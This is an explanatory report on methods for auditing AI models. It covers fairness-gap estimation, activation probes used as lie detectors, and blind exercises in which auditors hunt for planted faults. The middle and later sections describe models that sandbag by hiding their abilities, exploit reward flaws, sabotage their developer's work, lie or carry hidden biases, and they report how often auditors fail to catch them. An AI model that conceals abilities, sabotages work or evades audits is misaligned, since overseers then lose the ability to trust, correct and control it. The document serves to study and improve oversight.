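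The fairness gap was the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Deeper access added little because the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs, and the main difficulty is having too few of them. If an auditor splits n queries evenly between two groups and compares their selection rates, the standard error is at most 1/√n, which is 0.50 for 4 queries and 0.10 for 100. A trained probe can improve on this comparison, but access to activations is not a substitute for more queries.

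In the swapped-answers task, when the auditor asked about one case, the developer returned the model's response to a similar case that the model had decided the other way. A hiring vendor could do this to hide a rejection. A probe given only the yes-or-no decision scored about 0.50 however many queries it had, because either decision is plausible on its own. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, the numerical score added 0.08, the layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably keeps details of the case that later layers discard, so the probe can detect that they do not match the question.

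In this experiment, the developer swapped in a different case but gave the auditor the real activations for it. Goyal and colleagues argue that activations from several layers are harder to fake than a single decision, but they did not test a developer who tried to fake them. An auditor who could run the model herself would not need to detect swapped answers.

For detecting lies, more data could partly make up for less access, and more access for less data. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer of activations. If a developer refuses to share activations, an auditor could therefore achieve nearly the same AUROC with thirty times as much data. With both 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the AUROC was 0.98. The benefit of access also depended on the model. Using only the text of replies, probes scored 0.91 on Google's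 Gemma and 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for the Mistral model. A regulator who based an access requirement on Gemma alone could therefore set it too low for the Mistral model.

Goyal and colleagues warn that three tasks cannot represent all audits. Two used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the third used benchmark data and a single audit goal. Other methods might do better with the same resources. The contour plots show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so an auditor with one attempt should expect somewhat worse results. The study gave no access beyond activations, so it does not test further training or the inspection of training data, two of the main reasons Casper and colleagues gave for wanting more than black-box access.

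### Lie detectors and unfamiliar lies

The probes were trained on lies that the models told when instructed to deceive. Goyal and colleagues then tested them on other kinds of lies. In one, a model claims not to know the answer to a question from a user who has said he wants to cause harm. In another, it chooses a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on the new kinds. On the changed answers, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

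For probes with access to activations, training on more transcripts usually made them slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. Deeper access also made the probes worse on the changed answers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to deceive, which Messick would call construct-irrelevant variance. An auditor who tested only the familiar kind of lie would have reported a nearly perfect lie detector.

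Psychologists have similar trouble when they use evidence about how people arrive at their answers. A long pause may mean that someone is lying, is thinking hard or has misheard the question, so pauses are evidence of lying only if a study has connected the two in a similar setting. Activations may bring an auditor closer to the process behind a response than the response does, but she still has to validate her reading of them. To validate a lie detector based on activations, she would need to show that its score rises for several kinds of lie and stays low for honest mistakes and fiction.

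### Fewer queries for a fairness audit

Since queries matter more than access when estimating a fairness gap, an outsider can gain a lot by choosing them well. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, designed a method for doing this with black-box access. Their fairness measure compares how well a system ranks examples from two groups:

Δ = AUC(group 0) − AUC(group 1)

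For a hate-speech filter, a group's AUC is the probability that the filter scores a randomly chosen toxic comment about that group above a randomly chosen harmless one.

The auditor starts with a large pool of examples whose correct labels and groups she knows, and sends a small sample to the system. She then trains two stand-in models that must roughly reproduce the system's scores on that sample, one to make Δ as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. Their two values of Δ form an interval of plausible gaps. Next she queries the examples on which the stand-ins disagree most, because those answers will rule out more of the remaining possibilities. She repeats these steps until the interval is narrow enough.

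On a hate-speech classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased, the method's average error fell below 0.02 after 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for random sampling in fixed proportions from each group. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini inferred people's occupations from short biographies, the method took 340 queries to reach the same threshold and random sampling took 1,748. The difference on the occupation task was much smaller when an error of 0.05 was acceptable, with the method taking 148 queries and random sampling 212.

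These counts are optimistic for a real audit, because the researchers knew the true gap and could see when the error fell below 0.02. An auditor has to use the width of the interval to decide when to stop, which is not always reliable. The interval contained the true gap in at least 95 per cent of rounds for the hate-speech classifier, but in only 33 to 37 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, which the small stand-ins could not imitate as well. Averaged over all rounds, the true gap lay about 0.01 outside the interval, a sizeable miss given that GPT-4.1-mini's true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045. Hartmann and colleagues advise treating the interval as a rough guide when the stand-ins differ in design from the system.

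Even an accurate interval covers only one fairness measure, on one pool of examples, at one time. It doesn't account for wrong labels in the pool, users who differ from the people in it, or later updates to the system. The method also needs a lot of computing power because the auditor retrains the stand-ins every round. A journalist who pays for each query may still find the method worthwhile, though perhaps not without access to graphics processors.

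### Blind searches for planted faults

An auditor measuring a fairness gap knows what she is looking for. Researchers use blind exercises to test how well auditors detect faults that nobody has described to them. In these exercises, one team plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* reports that three of the teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). According to Goyal and colleagues, access to the model's weights and training data led to success, and the team limited to an API failed. People often cite this result first when they argue for deeper access, but it is weak evidence. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be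 the API team. The exercise also doesn't establish whether the weights or the training data mattered more, and training data counts as outside-the-box access.

In a harder exercise run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic, auditors with deep access still misclassified most of the models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how auditors examined five models, two of which concealed their abilities during tests. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations, the auditors classified only one model correctly. They flagged all three models that weren't concealing abilities and cleared one of the two that were. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected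 from tossing a coin for each model.

The other team had given the sound models harmless oddities to attract suspicion, so false alarms would probably be rarer in an ordinary audit. Being allowed to train the models still helped. Training on a single correct answer from a test restored the full performance of both concealing models, but it sometimes improved the sound ones too. An auditor could therefore use it to measure what a model can do, even if they couldn't tell whether the model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small to estimate detection rates.

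Sheshadri and colleagues used a larger sample of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor was an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and the researchers counted an investigation as a success if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

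| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0 |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2 |
| Choosing the opening words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6 |
| Any one of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3 |

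The best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one group of models but gave little or no benefit on the others. Altering activations to make models more honest was counterproductive because models often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor followed those false leads. Looking inside sometimes helped. On one model with a bias against AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with a tool that breaks activations into recognisable topics. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools when they were combined with a helper.

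These results do not show that an ordinary customer account is enough, because continuing raw text or choosing a reply's opening words requires control over the conversation's format, which developers may not offer to customers. The auditor also used its tools poorly, so a more capable one might get more out of activations. In two-thirds of the investigations where it could have continued raw text without a helper, it never tried. Averaged over all tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models to 22.2 per cent on the hardest.

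Having a person read the evidence can help more than adding another tool. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested a light version of its audit on three models that sabotaged the company's work and two that did not. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. Its summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two was lost among thousands of less serious oddities. A researcher who read the most suspicious transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. The saboteurs did not try to hide, so the exercise shows that the audit can catch obvious faults. With only three saboteurs, catching all of them is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 37 per cent.

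Auditors may find more as methods improve. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to expose a model's hidden behaviour by training it briefly on a small, fixed set of examples. The auditor does not need to know what triggers the behaviour. The method worked in controlled settings, but nobody has yet compared it with other auditing methods.

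### What a clean audit is worth

After auditing its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic named validation as one of two major challenges for such audits, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. An auditor who finds nothing has to ask what she might have missed. The 3/n bound limits how often a system fails in trials like those she ran, but it does not show how often her methods would find a fault that exists. That is the detection rate, d. If a share π of all systems have a fault and the audit wrongly flags a share f of the sound ones, the share of passed systems that are still faulty is

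π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose 20 out of every 100 systems have a fault and the audit raises no false alarms. If the audit catches half of the faulty systems, the other 10 pass along with the 80 sound ones, so 11 per cent of the systems that pass are faulty. If it catches 90 per cent, only 2 faulty systems pass, and the share falls to 2.4 per cent. At AuditBench's detection rates, the share would be 14 per cent after an audit by chat alone and 9.5 per cent after one using the best tool.

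False alarms also reduce the value of a clean result. If an audit catches half of the faulty systems but also flags half of the sound ones, the share of faulty systems among those that pass is still 20 per cent, the same as before the audit. AuditBench cannot supply a false-alarm rate for the formula because all its models had a planted behaviour.

The share of systems that are faulty before an audit matters as much as the audit. If only 1 per cent have a fault, 0.5 per cent of those that pass a mediocre audit will be faulty, so most of the reassurance comes from faults being rare. A post on Redwood Research's blog makes this argument about current assessments of whether models are misaligned. Its author thinks that models at the level of Anthropic's Mythos are unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the assessments find, but that developers will have to rely more on audits as models become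 more capable and better at evading detection.

Auditors should therefore report their detection rates on known faults and their false-alarm rates. They should measure both with the same methods, access and time as in the real audit, because changing any of these can change the result. They also need to test on enough faults to estimate the detection rate precisely. If a team finds 9 out of 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 56 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. At the lower end, 10 per cent of the systems it passed in the 20 per cent example would still be faulty, which is hardly better than after an audit that catches half.

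Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may be true of their own models, since brief, narrow training can leave recognisable traces in a model's activations. Detection rates for planted faults are therefore probably higher than they would be for natural ones. To check this, auditors could include models with faults that developers discovered only after release, and see whether a team unaware of those faults finds them.
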